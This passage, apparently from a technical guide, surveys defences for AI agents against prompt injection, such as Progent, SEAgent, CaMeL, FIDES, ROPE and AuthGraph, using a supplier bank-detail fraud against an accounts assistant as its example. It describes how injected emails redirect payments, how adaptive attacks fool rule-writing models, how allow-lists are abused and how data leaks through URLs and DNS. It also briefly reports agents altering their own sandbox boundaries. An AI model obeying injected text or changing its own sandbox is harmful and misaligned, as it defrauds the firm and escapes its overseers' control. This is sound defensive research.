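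The payment rule works only if the supplier record is correct. If the same criminal phones a colleague and persuades her to change the account number, the program will accept the new number. The 30-day approval rule gives the firm another chance to notice, but only if the clerk actually checks before approving.

The policy also creates work. An electricity bill has no purchase order, so a person has to pay it. A genuine supplier who writes from a new address gets no automatic reply. The firm can add exceptions for these cases, but an attacker who learns about an exception can use it too.

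### Whose credentials the call uses

The database and the payment service independently accept or reject each call based on its credential. A narrow credential, such as one that allows only reading supplier records, therefore still protects the firm if the policy program has a bug or somebody bypasses it.

Many services issue credentials through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token, which it presents with each request. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that OAuth 2.0 works badly for agents when applied unchanged, because the agent either reuses the user's own token, so the service can't tell the agent from the user, or holds a broad key that never changes.

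In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, instead proposes always giving the agent its own identity. Under his proposal, an agent doing a job for the business acts under that identity alone, with permissions for that job. If it does a task for one person, each request also carries that person's identity, and the agent can do only what both it and the person are allowed to do.

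The accounts assistant reads the shared inbox for the whole department, so it can do that under its own identity. When it schedules a payment at the clerk's request, the request should carry her identity as well. Suppose she may edit supplier records and pay up to £20,000, while the assistant may pay up to £5,000 and edit nothing. When acting for her, the assistant can do only what both are allowed to do, which is pay up to £5,000. A trainee with no payment rights can't get around her own limits by asking the assistant to pay. But this arrangement doesn't prevent a payment that both the clerk and the assistant are allowed to make.

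The firm also has to protect the agent's credentials. A short-lived token limits how long a thief can use it, but Thakker warns that this protection disappears if the agent also holds a refresh token, which it can exchange for new ones. A safer design keeps credentials away from the agent, so an injected instruction can't make the agent reveal them. The agent sends its request to a proxy, which confirms the agent's identity, obtains a token for that one call and attaches it to the outgoing request.

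A proxy can also become a confused deputy. If it attaches a valid credential to every request it receives, an agent under an attacker's influence can ask it to change a supplier's bank details without stealing the credential. The proxy supplies the authority, much as Tymshare's compiler did for the customer who named the billing file. Thakker recommends treating the proxy like any other privileged program, with a separate identity for each agent behind it, minimal permissions and a list of permitted destinations. If all the firm's agents share one credential behind the proxy, the firm can't tell from the logs which agent made a call.

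Tokens also do little to control how an agent combines its permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that OAuth determines, when it issues a token, whether a client may use a resource on a user's behalf. That check doesn't account for what the agent does afterwards, or for which permitted operations become dangerous together. Reading the inbox and sending a reply are each fine alone, but an assistant with both permissions can send one supplier's prices to another.

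When one agent passes work to another, the standard can record the chain of agents, but it does not automatically reduce the permissions at each step. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that stop a later agent from receiving more permissions than the earlier one had. Microsoft advises every service along the way to check the permissions again and not trust the software that called it.

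### What the software can reach

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a program can use. An assistant that only calls three connectors can still need one, because some program has to open the spreadsheets and PDFs that suppliers send, and many agents now write short scripts for tasks such as adding up a column of figures. The policy program can check the call that starts a script, but not what the script does once it is running.

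NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives this as its main reason for setting limits in the operating system, where they cover every process the agent starts. NVIDIA's security testers consider it mandatory to block network connections to arbitrary sites, writes to files outside the agent's working folder, and any changes to the agent's configuration files, wherever those are. Configuration files need special protection because some contain commands that run outside the sandbox and others list what the agent may do. The firm could give the accounts assistant one folder for attachments, empty it every night, and keep the policy on a different machine.

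Thakker would start every agent with no network access. Before adding any, he asks whether the agent combines private data, text from people outside the company's control, and a way to send data out. The accounts assistant has all three. It should be able to reach only the mail server, the database and the payment service, each by its exact name.

Even a short list of approved addresses leaves gaps. A request to an approved website can carry stolen data in the web address, and Thakker doesn't think network controls can solve this. NVIDIA also restricts DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because an attacker can hide data in the lookups. When the assistant emails a stranger, the sandbox can detect only a connection to the firm's own mail server, so the firm has to rely on the rule about recipients.

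Thakker's stricter solution is to require approval before an agent that has read untrusted content sends data out or does anything consequential. The clerk would then have to approve every reply and every payment. That might suit a department that sends ten replies a day, but with two hundred she would probably start approving them without reading them, a habit NVIDIA also warns about.

Some limits are better placed in other systems. Thakker wants the rules that protect important code to be set in the version-control system, where they hold even if a coding agent bypasses its own policy. The accounts department could similarly ask its bank to reject payments to anyone not on an approved list.

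### Progent and rules written for each task

The policy for the accounts assistant fits one job. A general-purpose assistant gets many kinds of requests, and a single set of rules loose enough to allow them all would stop few attacks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model writes a new policy for each request and ordinary code enforces it.

A Progent rule either allows or forbids calls to one tool, subject to conditions on the arguments. For example, a rule can let the agent send Slack messages only to a user called alice. The check sits between the agent and its tools. It applies the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that matches neither. When it blocks a call, it stops the agent, asks the user, or returns an error message so the agent can try something else, depending on the rule.

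Developers can build the check into the agent or run it as a separate proxy. A proxy needs no change to the agent, but it covers only the tools that the agent calls through it. The conditions in the rules can compare arguments with fixed values or with one another, but can't look anything up in a database. To enforce the accounts policy, the firm would therefore have to load a current list of suppliers and account numbers into the rules, or put that part of the check in the payment tool.

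In Progent, the model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before it has seen any outside text. That policy often doesn't permit everything the task requires. If the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, nobody knows which tools the agent needs until it has read the email. Progent therefore lets the model propose policy changes during the task, even though an attacker may have written the text that prompted them.

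Progent deals with this risk by adopting a new policy automatically only if it allows no tool call that the old policy would have blocked. To check this, a solver (a program that tests whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions) searches for a call that the new policy allows and the old one blocks. Changing "pay any listed supplier up to £5,000" to "pay the packaging supplier up to £3,000" passes. Adding the function that edits supplier records fails, and Progent sends the change for approval. An injection can fool the model that writes the rules, but it can't add a permission without approval. That approval can come from a person or an automatic setting, including one that accepts everything.

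People can also write fixed policies that apply to every task, and rank them so that the organisation's rules take priority over a user's. If no fixed rule matches a call, Progent applies the policy that the model wrote. A fixed rule allowing payments to listed accounts would therefore leave payments to unlisted ones subject to the model's policy, so the firm would also need a rule that explicitly forbids them.

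*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticised Progent because people make mistakes when they write rules by hand, and because malicious text could lead the update step to loosen the limits. The approval step addresses the second criticism only if the approver is careful. It doesn't address the first, which applies equally to the accounts policy above.

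### How well Progent works

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule-writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and left utility about the same. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every proposed expansion of the policy to imitate a careless user, so this result doesn't depend on a person making good decisions. Without any updates, the initial policy reduced the rate to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero with a person reviewing each expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer would recognise and reject an attacker's address. Only 6% of updates needed approval.

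A simpler defence, which picks a set of tools for each task without checking their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and reduced utility more. This would make sense if many tasks need a tool that is also useful to the attacker.

Shi and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks, including instructions for the rule-writing model to permit the attacker's tools. These raised the attack success rate only slightly. The researchers left out two AgentDojo attacks that try to make the agent choose a different hotel, explaining that Progent isn't meant to stop an attacker from influencing a choice among permitted options.

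Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the test in June 2026 with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, as both agent and rule-writer. They used the first eight tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, to try to get the rule-writer to allow it.

| Setting | Attack success, no defence | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under attack, no defence | With Progent |
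|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

Progent again stopped most attacks, but its drawbacks were much greater. The agent completed far fewer tasks in two of the three settings, and each task took about 15 times as many calls to a language model. A 7B model may be bad at writing rules, which would explain some of the drop in completed tasks. In the office setting, no attacks succeeded even without Progent, and the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it.

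The 2.6% is weak evidence that Progent resists adaptive attackers. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's gentler wording made the agent itself less likely to obey, which would explain why it did worse than the ordinary attack. They tried only one adaptive attack, without the automatic optimisation that Nasr and colleagues used against the twelve earlier defences. The study is also small and not peer-reviewed, and it comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools of this kind.

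Even a reliable attack success rate wouldn't show how many unnecessary permissions a policy leaves open, because the attacks in a benchmark try only some of them. *Ajar* (2026) measures this directly. It tests a defence on both necessary and unnecessary tool calls for a task and records which ones the defence allows, giving more weight to the more harmful calls. Among five defences on AgentDojo, two had almost identical scores for excess permissions but differed by 37 percentage points in the share of ordinary tasks completed. A firm can therefore end up with far fewer completed tasks without getting tighter permissions. It could run the same kind of test on its own policy by listing calls the assistant should never make and checking that the program refuses them all.

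### Mandatory access control

In mandatory access control, an administrator sets system-wide rules that individual users and programs can't relax. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents in a framework called SEAgent. Its rules mostly refer to labels on tools, agents and databases, so the administrator doesn't need a separate rule for every tool. A tool's labels record whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its effects are, and whether its output comes from an unchecked source.

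SEAgent keeps a graph of which tools and agents have passed information to each other while handling a request. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for forbidden paths. One rule blocks any moderately or highly sensitive write action after the use of a tool that returns unchecked outside content. Other rules extend this to poisoned databases and to untrusted agents that ask a trusted agent to act for them.

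With these rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo or on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent. In the accounts department, however, the same rule would make SEAgent block every payment the assistant tried to schedule after reading the mail, including legitimate ones, because the inbox returns unchecked outside content and scheduling a payment is a highly sensitive writing action. The administrator could change "deny" to "ask", which SEAgent supports, but the clerk would again have to approve each payment.

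The reported effect on ordinary work is small, but Ji and colleagues measured it on a different benchmark, API-Bank, so we don't know how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks an agent could still complete under rules strict enough to stop all its attacks. When each API-Bank task was a single request, SEAgent wrongly blocked only two, both after the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia. Although anyone can edit Wikipedia, Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted, which would prevent these two errors.

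The suggestion points to a weakness in fixed labels. One label covers everything a tool returns, so the system treats a message from the firm's finance director the same as one from a stranger, unless it also tracks the source of each piece of text. SEAgent also allows any action that no rule matches, which is the opposite of the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. If an administrator forgets to label a new payment tool as sensitive, nothing will block it.

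### Harm within the rules

An attacker can sometimes succeed through actions the agent is allowed to take. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of attacks that tamper with the task the agent is already doing. In one case, an agent has to settle a dispute over a damaged item by issuing a refund. The platform's order record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's evidence puts the refund at $1,074.99. If the agent accepts the buyer's figure, it uses the right tool and pays the right person, but refunds the wrong amount.

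The attackers in these cases are ordinary participants, such as vendors and buyers, writing in places where the agent would expect to hear from them. Many of their texts contain no instructions. A buyer might state a false policy, or say that the displayed amount leaves out a repair allowance. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection because the buyer is trying to settle a question he has no authority to settle. In all 90 of their cases, the user's request specifies which source has that authority.

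Progent barely reduced the attack success rate, from 17.0% to 15.4% averaged over five models, while the share of tasks completed with no attack present fell from 95.3% to 74.9%. Zhang and colleagues also counted the harmful calls that two of the models made. Progent blocked 5 of 64 for one model and 3 of 52 for the other, in every case because of the call's arguments rather than the tool being called.

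This result applies only to rules that a model writes. The model can't know the correct refund before the agent opens the order record, and afterwards it may also have read the buyer's false claim. A person who knows the business can write a rule that always takes the refund amount from the order record. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest accepting each important argument only from a source with the authority to set it. The accounts policy already does this for the account number and the maximum payment. With hand-written rules of this kind, Progent would probably have stopped many more of the wrong amounts.

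It would have done less to prevent harmful wording. In 38 of the 90 cases, the harm is in free text, such as the body of an email or a note explaining a decision, and no database holds the correct wording. The accounts policy also has gaps where the email is the firm's only source of information. If the packaging supplier says it has delivered everything when half the boxes are missing, the assistant may pay the full invoice, because the account is correct and the amount is within the purchase order. The firm could require a delivery record from its own warehouse rather than rely on the supplier's claim.

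Permissions also don't stop the assistant from giving the clerk a false report. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text from Progent's scope and leave them to defences in the model. NVIDIA's guidance also excludes manipulated output, which it treats as the user's responsibility. A clerk who sees only the assistant's summary would struggle to meet that responsibility. The firm could show her the original email beside the summary, and require her to call the supplier on a number already on file before she changes any bank details.

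### Can an allow-list help the attacker?

Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security argued at a conference covered by Infosecurity Magazine that controls designed for people can fail when an agent does the work. In some attacks, he said, allow-lists helped the attacker because the commands the agent needed were already approved. In others, the agent's output changed the boundaries of its sandbox.

Many agents ask the user before each action but skip the prompt for commands on an allow-list. If the list includes a command that can start other programs, an attacker can use it to run those programs without anyone seeing a prompt. NVIDIA describes the same technique, in which attackers reach a restricted tool through an approved one.

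This is a good argument against broad allow-list entries and for putting operating-system limits underneath the list, but not for switching to a list of forbidden commands. Thakker prefers an allow-list for coding agents because they will always find a command that nobody thought to forbid. The agents that changed their own sandboxes are a reason to block all writes to configuration files, as NVIDIA does. Fogel himself wants firms to constrain what an agent can do after an injection succeeds, and recommends short-lived credentials and fast monitoring.

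The accounts department should therefore be careful about which payments the agent can make without the clerk's approval. An attacker has little to gain from a payment to a long-standing account for an amount that matches an open order. Unconditional permission to schedule payments would also save the clerk many approvals, but it would let an attacker choose where the money goes by hiding instructions in text the agent reads.

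## Can an agent's permissions depend on where its data came from?

The accounts policy gives the assistant the same permissions whether it has just read the clerk's request or a stranger's email. A firm can also make the permissions depend on what the assistant has read. David C recommends a simple version, in which a language model's privileges drop to a party's own while it processes that party's text. The firm wouldn't let an outsider edit supplier records, so the assistant shouldn't be able to edit them while it handles an outsider's email. David C credits the idea to an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista on X.

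### Dropping to the level of the sender

A supplier may ask about its own invoices, so under the privilege-drop rule the assistant could look up the packaging supplier's invoices while handling its email and reply to the address on record. The hidden paragraph couldn't make the assistant change bank details or schedule a payment, because the assistant couldn't do either while handling that email. If the mail server can't confirm who sent the email, the assistant should have only a stranger's privileges, which may be none.

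The rule becomes stricter when the assistant reads several emails in one session. Any of them might influence the next tool call, so the assistant should keep only the permissions that all the senders share. Neither the packaging supplier nor the cleaning contractor is allowed to see the other's invoices, so after reading emails from both, the assistant could not look up either company's invoices. The firm could avoid this by starting a new session for each email, with none of the earlier text in the prompt.

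Kenneth Biba described a similar scheme in 1977 to protect data from improper changes. His model ranks programs and data by integrity, which roughly means how trustworthy they are. Narisetty and colleagues apply two of its rules to agents. A program that reads data below its own level drops to that level, and no program may write to anything above its level. When the assistant reads a stranger's email, it drops to the stranger's level and can no longer write to the supplier records, which rank higher. Both rules are necessary because the drop has no effect unless something also blocks the write. David C's rule is finer in one respect, since it can give different permissions to two suppliers with the same rank.

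In either scheme, the assistant's privileges stay low until someone with authority approves an action. An assistant that starts by reading the inbox could not pay anyone for the rest of the session without the clerk's approval. SEAgent's rule about unchecked outside content has the same effect.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Some deployers want a test they can apply to a list of tools before they build anything. In June 2025, Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent with all three to steal data. Vinay Thakker's test for network access, described earlier, checks for the same combination.

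Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025, partly inspired by Willison's warning. Under the rule, an agent should be able to do at most two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or another reliable check.

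| | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| What it has access to | Private data | Private data or sensitive systems |
| What it can do | Communicate externally | Communicate externally or change state |
| Harm in view | Theft of data | Theft of data and unauthorised actions |
| Advice | Avoid the combination | Allow two properties per session, and supervise any agent that needs all three |

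The difference matters for the supplier fraud. Suppose the assistant can read emails and edit supplier records, but can't send anything outside the firm. It lacks the external communication needed for the lethal trifecta, but it still has all three of Meta's properties because editing a record changes state. An attacker could use that ability to replace a bank account number.

Two properties can be enough for an attack, however. Willison objected that an agent can do harm if it reads untrusted text and can change state, even without private data. Meta had marked that pair as safe in its diagram and changed the wording to "lower risk". Meta also replied that the rule counts any system that matters as sensitive, so an agent without access to sensitive systems could change only unimportant things. This broad definition makes the rule sounder but harder to apply, because the deployer has to decide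 which systems matter. An assistant that only reads emails and supplier records can still give the clerk a false report.

Both tests are also coarse. The accounts assistant needs all three of Meta's properties, so the Rule of Two would require supervision of every session, even when the assistant pays a supplier's usual account. A finer method tracks the source of each piece of data, so the firm can allow that payment but refuse one to an account number from an email.

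### Keeping the email away from the planner

If reading an email lowers the assistant's privileges, one answer is to have a different model read it. Willison proposed this in 2023 as the dual-model pattern. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how it works:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work. It can call tools but never reads untrusted text.
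2. When somebody has to read an email, the privileged model passes the job to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
3. The orchestrator, a piece of ordinary software, stores the quarantined model's answer and gives the privileged model only a name for it, such as VAR1.
4. The privileged model can use that name in a tool call. The orchestrator inserts the real value just before the call runs.

The hidden paragraph can still corrupt the quarantined model's answer, but that model can't call tools, and the privileged model never receives the paragraph.

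CaMeL, from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, takes this further. Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The privileged model writes its entire plan as a program before anyone opens the mail. For the accounts assistant, the program might look like this:

```
for email in mail.read_new():
    number = quarantined_model("Which invoice is this about?", email)
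    invoice = invoices.find(number)
    payments.schedule(invoice, suppliers.account(invoice.supplier))
```

A special interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and who may read it. A value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' labels against a policy. An attacker can't add a line to the program by sending an email, because the program is complete before the quarantined model reads the email.

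The labels are needed because a fixed plan doesn't protect the values in it. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to his boss. A malicious calendar entry can't change the recipient or add a second email, but it can rewrite the message. The six designs they compare differ in what an attacker can still do.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
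|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Influence the choice through the user's request |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads outside text | Change the arguments, such as the body of a reply |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
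| Dual model | The planner refers to outside text only by name | Corrupt the value behind the name |
| Code-then-execute | The planner writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Corrupt values that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request before the model processes the results | Put instructions in the results |

All six patterns follow one principle: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current language models. They recommend building agents that can do less, which is more practical for an accounts department than for a company selling a general-purpose assistant.

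### Labels for trust and for secrecy

Researchers at Microsoft built a related system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025). It attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

When the agent combines data, the software combines the labels, an operation written ⊔. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted, so T ⊔ U = U. For confidentiality, only people who could read every input may read the result, so {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. Suppose the assistant drafts a reply using an email that the clerk and the packaging supplier may read and a price list that the clerk and her manager may read. Only the clerk may read the draft, so the software won't send it to the supplier.

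Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the first, an integrity policy, a consequential tool call can run only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. Under the second, a call that sends data out can run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data. The deployer can relax the integrity policy for particular arguments. For sending a message, the deployer might require a trusted recipient but allow untrusted text, since a useful reply often repeats something from the email it answers.

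*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both CaMeL and FIDES as versions of the dual-model pattern, but FIDES hides less from its planner. FIDES replaces data with a name only if reading the data would lower the planner's label. The planner can still read the hidden data if necessary, but the policy then blocks most consequential calls, much as David C's rule would.

FIDES also has a safer option, in which the planner asks the quarantined model a question and restricts the form of the answer, for example to yes or no. An injected email can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction, so the deployer may let the planner act after reading it.

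### Which argument the software refuses

To see how a system like this would handle the malicious email, suppose the clerk also asks the assistant to record any changes that suppliers have reported.

1. The planner reads the clerk's request, which is trusted, and calls the mail connector.
2. The connector returns the email. The software labels the body untrusted, stores it and shows the planner only the name `email_1.body`.
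3. The planner asks the quarantined model whether the email contains new bank details. The quarantined model reads the hidden paragraph and answers yes, and the policy allows the planner to see this one-bit answer. The planner then asks for the account number. The software stores it as `new_account`, with the same untrusted label as the email.
4. The planner calls `update_supplier` with the supplier's name and `new_account`. The policy requires a trusted account number, so the software refuses the call because of that argument.
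5. The planner schedules the payment for the invoice, using the account number on the supplier's record. Nobody has altered the record, so the money goes to the real supplier.

Step 5 has a problem because the invoice number came from the email, and FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything that went into the call. If the assistant looks up the invoice using an untrusted number, the whole result is untrusted, including the supplier's genuine account number, and the software would refuse the payment. The firm could avoid this by restricting the quarantined model's answer to a list of open invoices and writing a policy that accepts any invoice on the list. With 40 open invoices, the attacker could convey at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits, enough to choose the invoice but not to specify a new account.

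The accounts policy in the previous section also blocked this change, without labels, because its author knew in advance that no email should set a bank account number. Labels are more useful where nobody can write such a rule. For example, nobody can list every sentence that the assistant might wrongly send to a supplier, but the software can use a draft's sources to determine who may read it.

### What the protection costs

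With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, according to figures that Narisetty and colleagues cite. No injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent. They counted 21 when FIDES hid untrusted text but didn't check labels before tool calls, because the planner could open the hidden text and carry on. With the checks, they counted none. This last count excludes three cases that AgentDojo had scored as successes but that Costa and colleagues judged on inspection not to be real injections. The cases they excluded across all the systems they tested included attacks that only altered text.

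The cost in ordinary work was much larger than CaMeL's. The table shows the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Mean | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

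Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A firm that has no checks today would care more that completion fell from 84% without checks to 50% with FIDES. Some of that fall occurred because the model confused the names of hidden values or made unnecessary calls. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, completion in the travel setting rose from 41% to 68%. The rest of the fall is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES is designed to stop the agent from making payments after it reads the file.

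### Tests in which the plan has to change

AgentDojo is an easy test for systems that plan their steps before reading any data. In one task, the agent has to pay a bill stored in a named file, and it can plan both steps, reading the file and sending the money, before opening anything. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way.

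Li and colleagues' own benchmark has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo, and involves more than three applications. In every task, the agent has to plan as it goes and follow at least one harmless instruction from somebody other than the user. For example, a checkout page might include an instruction to log in first. Li and colleagues argue that older benchmarks let a defence score well by ignoring every outside instruction.

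Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks with either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded either, but an agent that did nothing would also score zero on both measures. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 53% of tasks with GPT-4o, compared with 79% for the undefended agent, and used 7.23 times as many tokens.

These AgentDojo results are worse than the 77% and roughly threefold token use reported earlier, most likely because o3 is better than GPT-4o at the reasoning needed to write a correct program in advance. A firm using a 2026 model might do even better on fixed tasks. But a better model still can't write steps in advance that depend on the contents of an unread email, so the zero on AgentDyn is probably due more to the design than to the model.

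AgentDyn is an extreme case in the other direction, because its creators chose only tasks that defeat a fixed plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should let untrusted data determine which actions it takes, and they expect such an assistant to lose little by planning in advance. By Costa and colleagues' count, the right actions depended on the data in 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks but 43.8% of its banking tasks. The accounts department could count how many of its own emails from one month would have changed what the assistant had to do.

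### Checking the origin of each argument

Two systems from 2026 let the agent read everything and change its plan, but check where the values in its tool calls came from. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) marks the arguments that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment, and gives each a default rule about acceptable origins. For each task, a language model adjusts the rules after reading only the user's request and other trusted information. Before a sensitive call, ordinary code checks that each value covered by an origin rule appears in full in an accepted source.

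The accepted sources are the user's request, content from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected fields in the user's own records. If the clerk asks the assistant to pay the packaging supplier's invoice, the account number might have to appear in the firm's records. If she asks it to pay into the account that her colleague Priya sent, a number in an email from Priya's authenticated address would be accepted. If the attacker poses as Priya, the number would be rejected because the mail system records a different sender.

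On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the attack success rate from 49.6% to 0.3%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 36.7% of tasks with ROPE, 46.7% with no defense, and 6.7% with Progent, the rule-writing system from the previous section. Three of ROPE's creators also worked on AgentDyn and knew the benchmark well, so a test by other researchers would be stronger evidence.

Ma and colleagues tested ROPE against a program that repeatedly rewrote each injection to get past the defence, and the attack success rate barely changed. This fits ROPE's design, because its code compares values and sources, not wording. The same program raised the attack success rate against DRIFT, a defence in which a language model judges the agent's actions, from 7.1% to 28.5% on one model.

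ROPE depends on a language model to choose its rules. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8. Cheaper models loosened the rules more often, and the attack success rate rose to as much as 5.8%. The rate fell to zero when the software ignored every change that made a rule looser than its default, but with a cheaper model choosing the rules, the agent then completed no more than 18.3% of tasks.

In AuthGraph, a system by Wang and colleagues, one model reads only the user's request and the list of tools, then graphs the expected tool calls and the tool that should supply each important argument. Another model graphs what the agent actually did, and a checker compares the two. In their example, a user wants a flight and a hotel, and a malicious hotel listing contains a fake flight code. In the expected graph, flight codes come from the flight search. The checker doesn't find the fake code in that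 search's results, so it blocks the booking.

With GPT-4o, AuthGraph reduced the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 39% to 2%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 53% to 51%. These are the best completion figures of the systems discussed here, but AuthGraph used about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent on AgentDojo. Its checker also relies on a language model for many of its decisions. When Wang and colleagues removed the step in which the model judges unexpected tool calls, the attack success rate on AgentDojo rose from 1% to 21%. Adaptive attacks weakened DRIFT and the detectors discussed earlier, so AuthGraph needs a similar test before a firm relies on the 2% figure.

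The two systems would also treat the clerk's request about supplier changes differently. If AuthGraph's expected graph lists the mail tool as the source of new bank details, the attacker's account number passes, because it came from that tool. ROPE can distinguish between senders, as long as the clerk has named the one she means.

### Getting the labels right

A label's accuracy depends on how it is assigned. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of field untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a firm can't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Their result of zero therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a firm would label its data correctly.

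The deployer and the tool providers have to do most of the labeling. If a mail connector returns one block of text, the software can't separate the authenticated sender from the message body. Some websites and data owners may also supply labels, which a later section considers. Somebody still has to decide how to treat unlabeled data. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats it as trusted, the opposite of a fail-safe default.

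Users can also defeat the labels by accident. These systems generally trust the user's request, so if the clerk copies a paragraph from an email into the request, the paragraph becomes trusted too. Similarly, an agent may save an attacker's text in a record field that it later treats as the firm's own data. ROPE's guarantee holds only if every value the agent writes to a protected field has passed a check at least as strict as the checks on that value's later uses.

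Even a correct label records only where a value came from. If a criminal has broken into the packaging supplier's mailbox, the mail server will still authenticate a message the criminal sends from it.

### When the email has to decide

Many useful tasks require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. Narisetty and colleagues give the example of reading an email and adding it to the calendar if it is a meeting request, and they regard such tasks as the deepest open problem in this approach. FIDES can handle the calendar task with a yes-or-no answer and a second query for the details. An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, which most users would tolerate, though they wouldn't tolerate a false payment.

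Ma and colleagues describe a case similar to the accounts department's work. A user asks the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it by following the instructions in the bill, which is the only place the payee's account number appears. ROPE refuses the payment, and would refuse an attacker's account number in the same place for the same reason. This was the main way ROPE prevented legitimate work. In runs without an attack, it blocked a call in 96 of the failed tasks, and in 83 of these the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

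Loosening the rule allows attacks that the stricter rule would block. Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in the main tests, 7 involved requests that let untrusted text alone determine a sensitive value. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to a legitimate recipient, and 23 succeeded through what the agent told the user.

The usual solution is to have a person approve the value, which works better for an occasional new payee than for dozens of values a day. The firm can reduce the number of approvals by adding regular payees to its records, which gives their account numbers a second, trusted source.

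### What an agent's actions reveal

Labels follow data from one value to the next, but an observer can also learn something from whether the agent acts at all. Suppose the assistant answers a supplier only if the manager has approved the supplier's invoice. Even if the reply contains nothing secret, the supplier can infer from receiving it that the manager has approved. An attacker who can influence the conditions under which an agent acts may be able to learn confidential facts this way, a little at a time.

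FIDES guarantees only that secret data won't flow directly into a place where outsiders can read it. Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger guarantee that also covers indirect leaks, because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything visible to outsiders once it had read anything secret. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL's creators demonstrated two indirect leaks in their own system. For the accounts department, indirect leaks are a smaller worry than a redirected payment, since each one reveals little. They matter more for an agent that handles medical records or merger plans, where a single yes or no can be valuable.

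### Use in products

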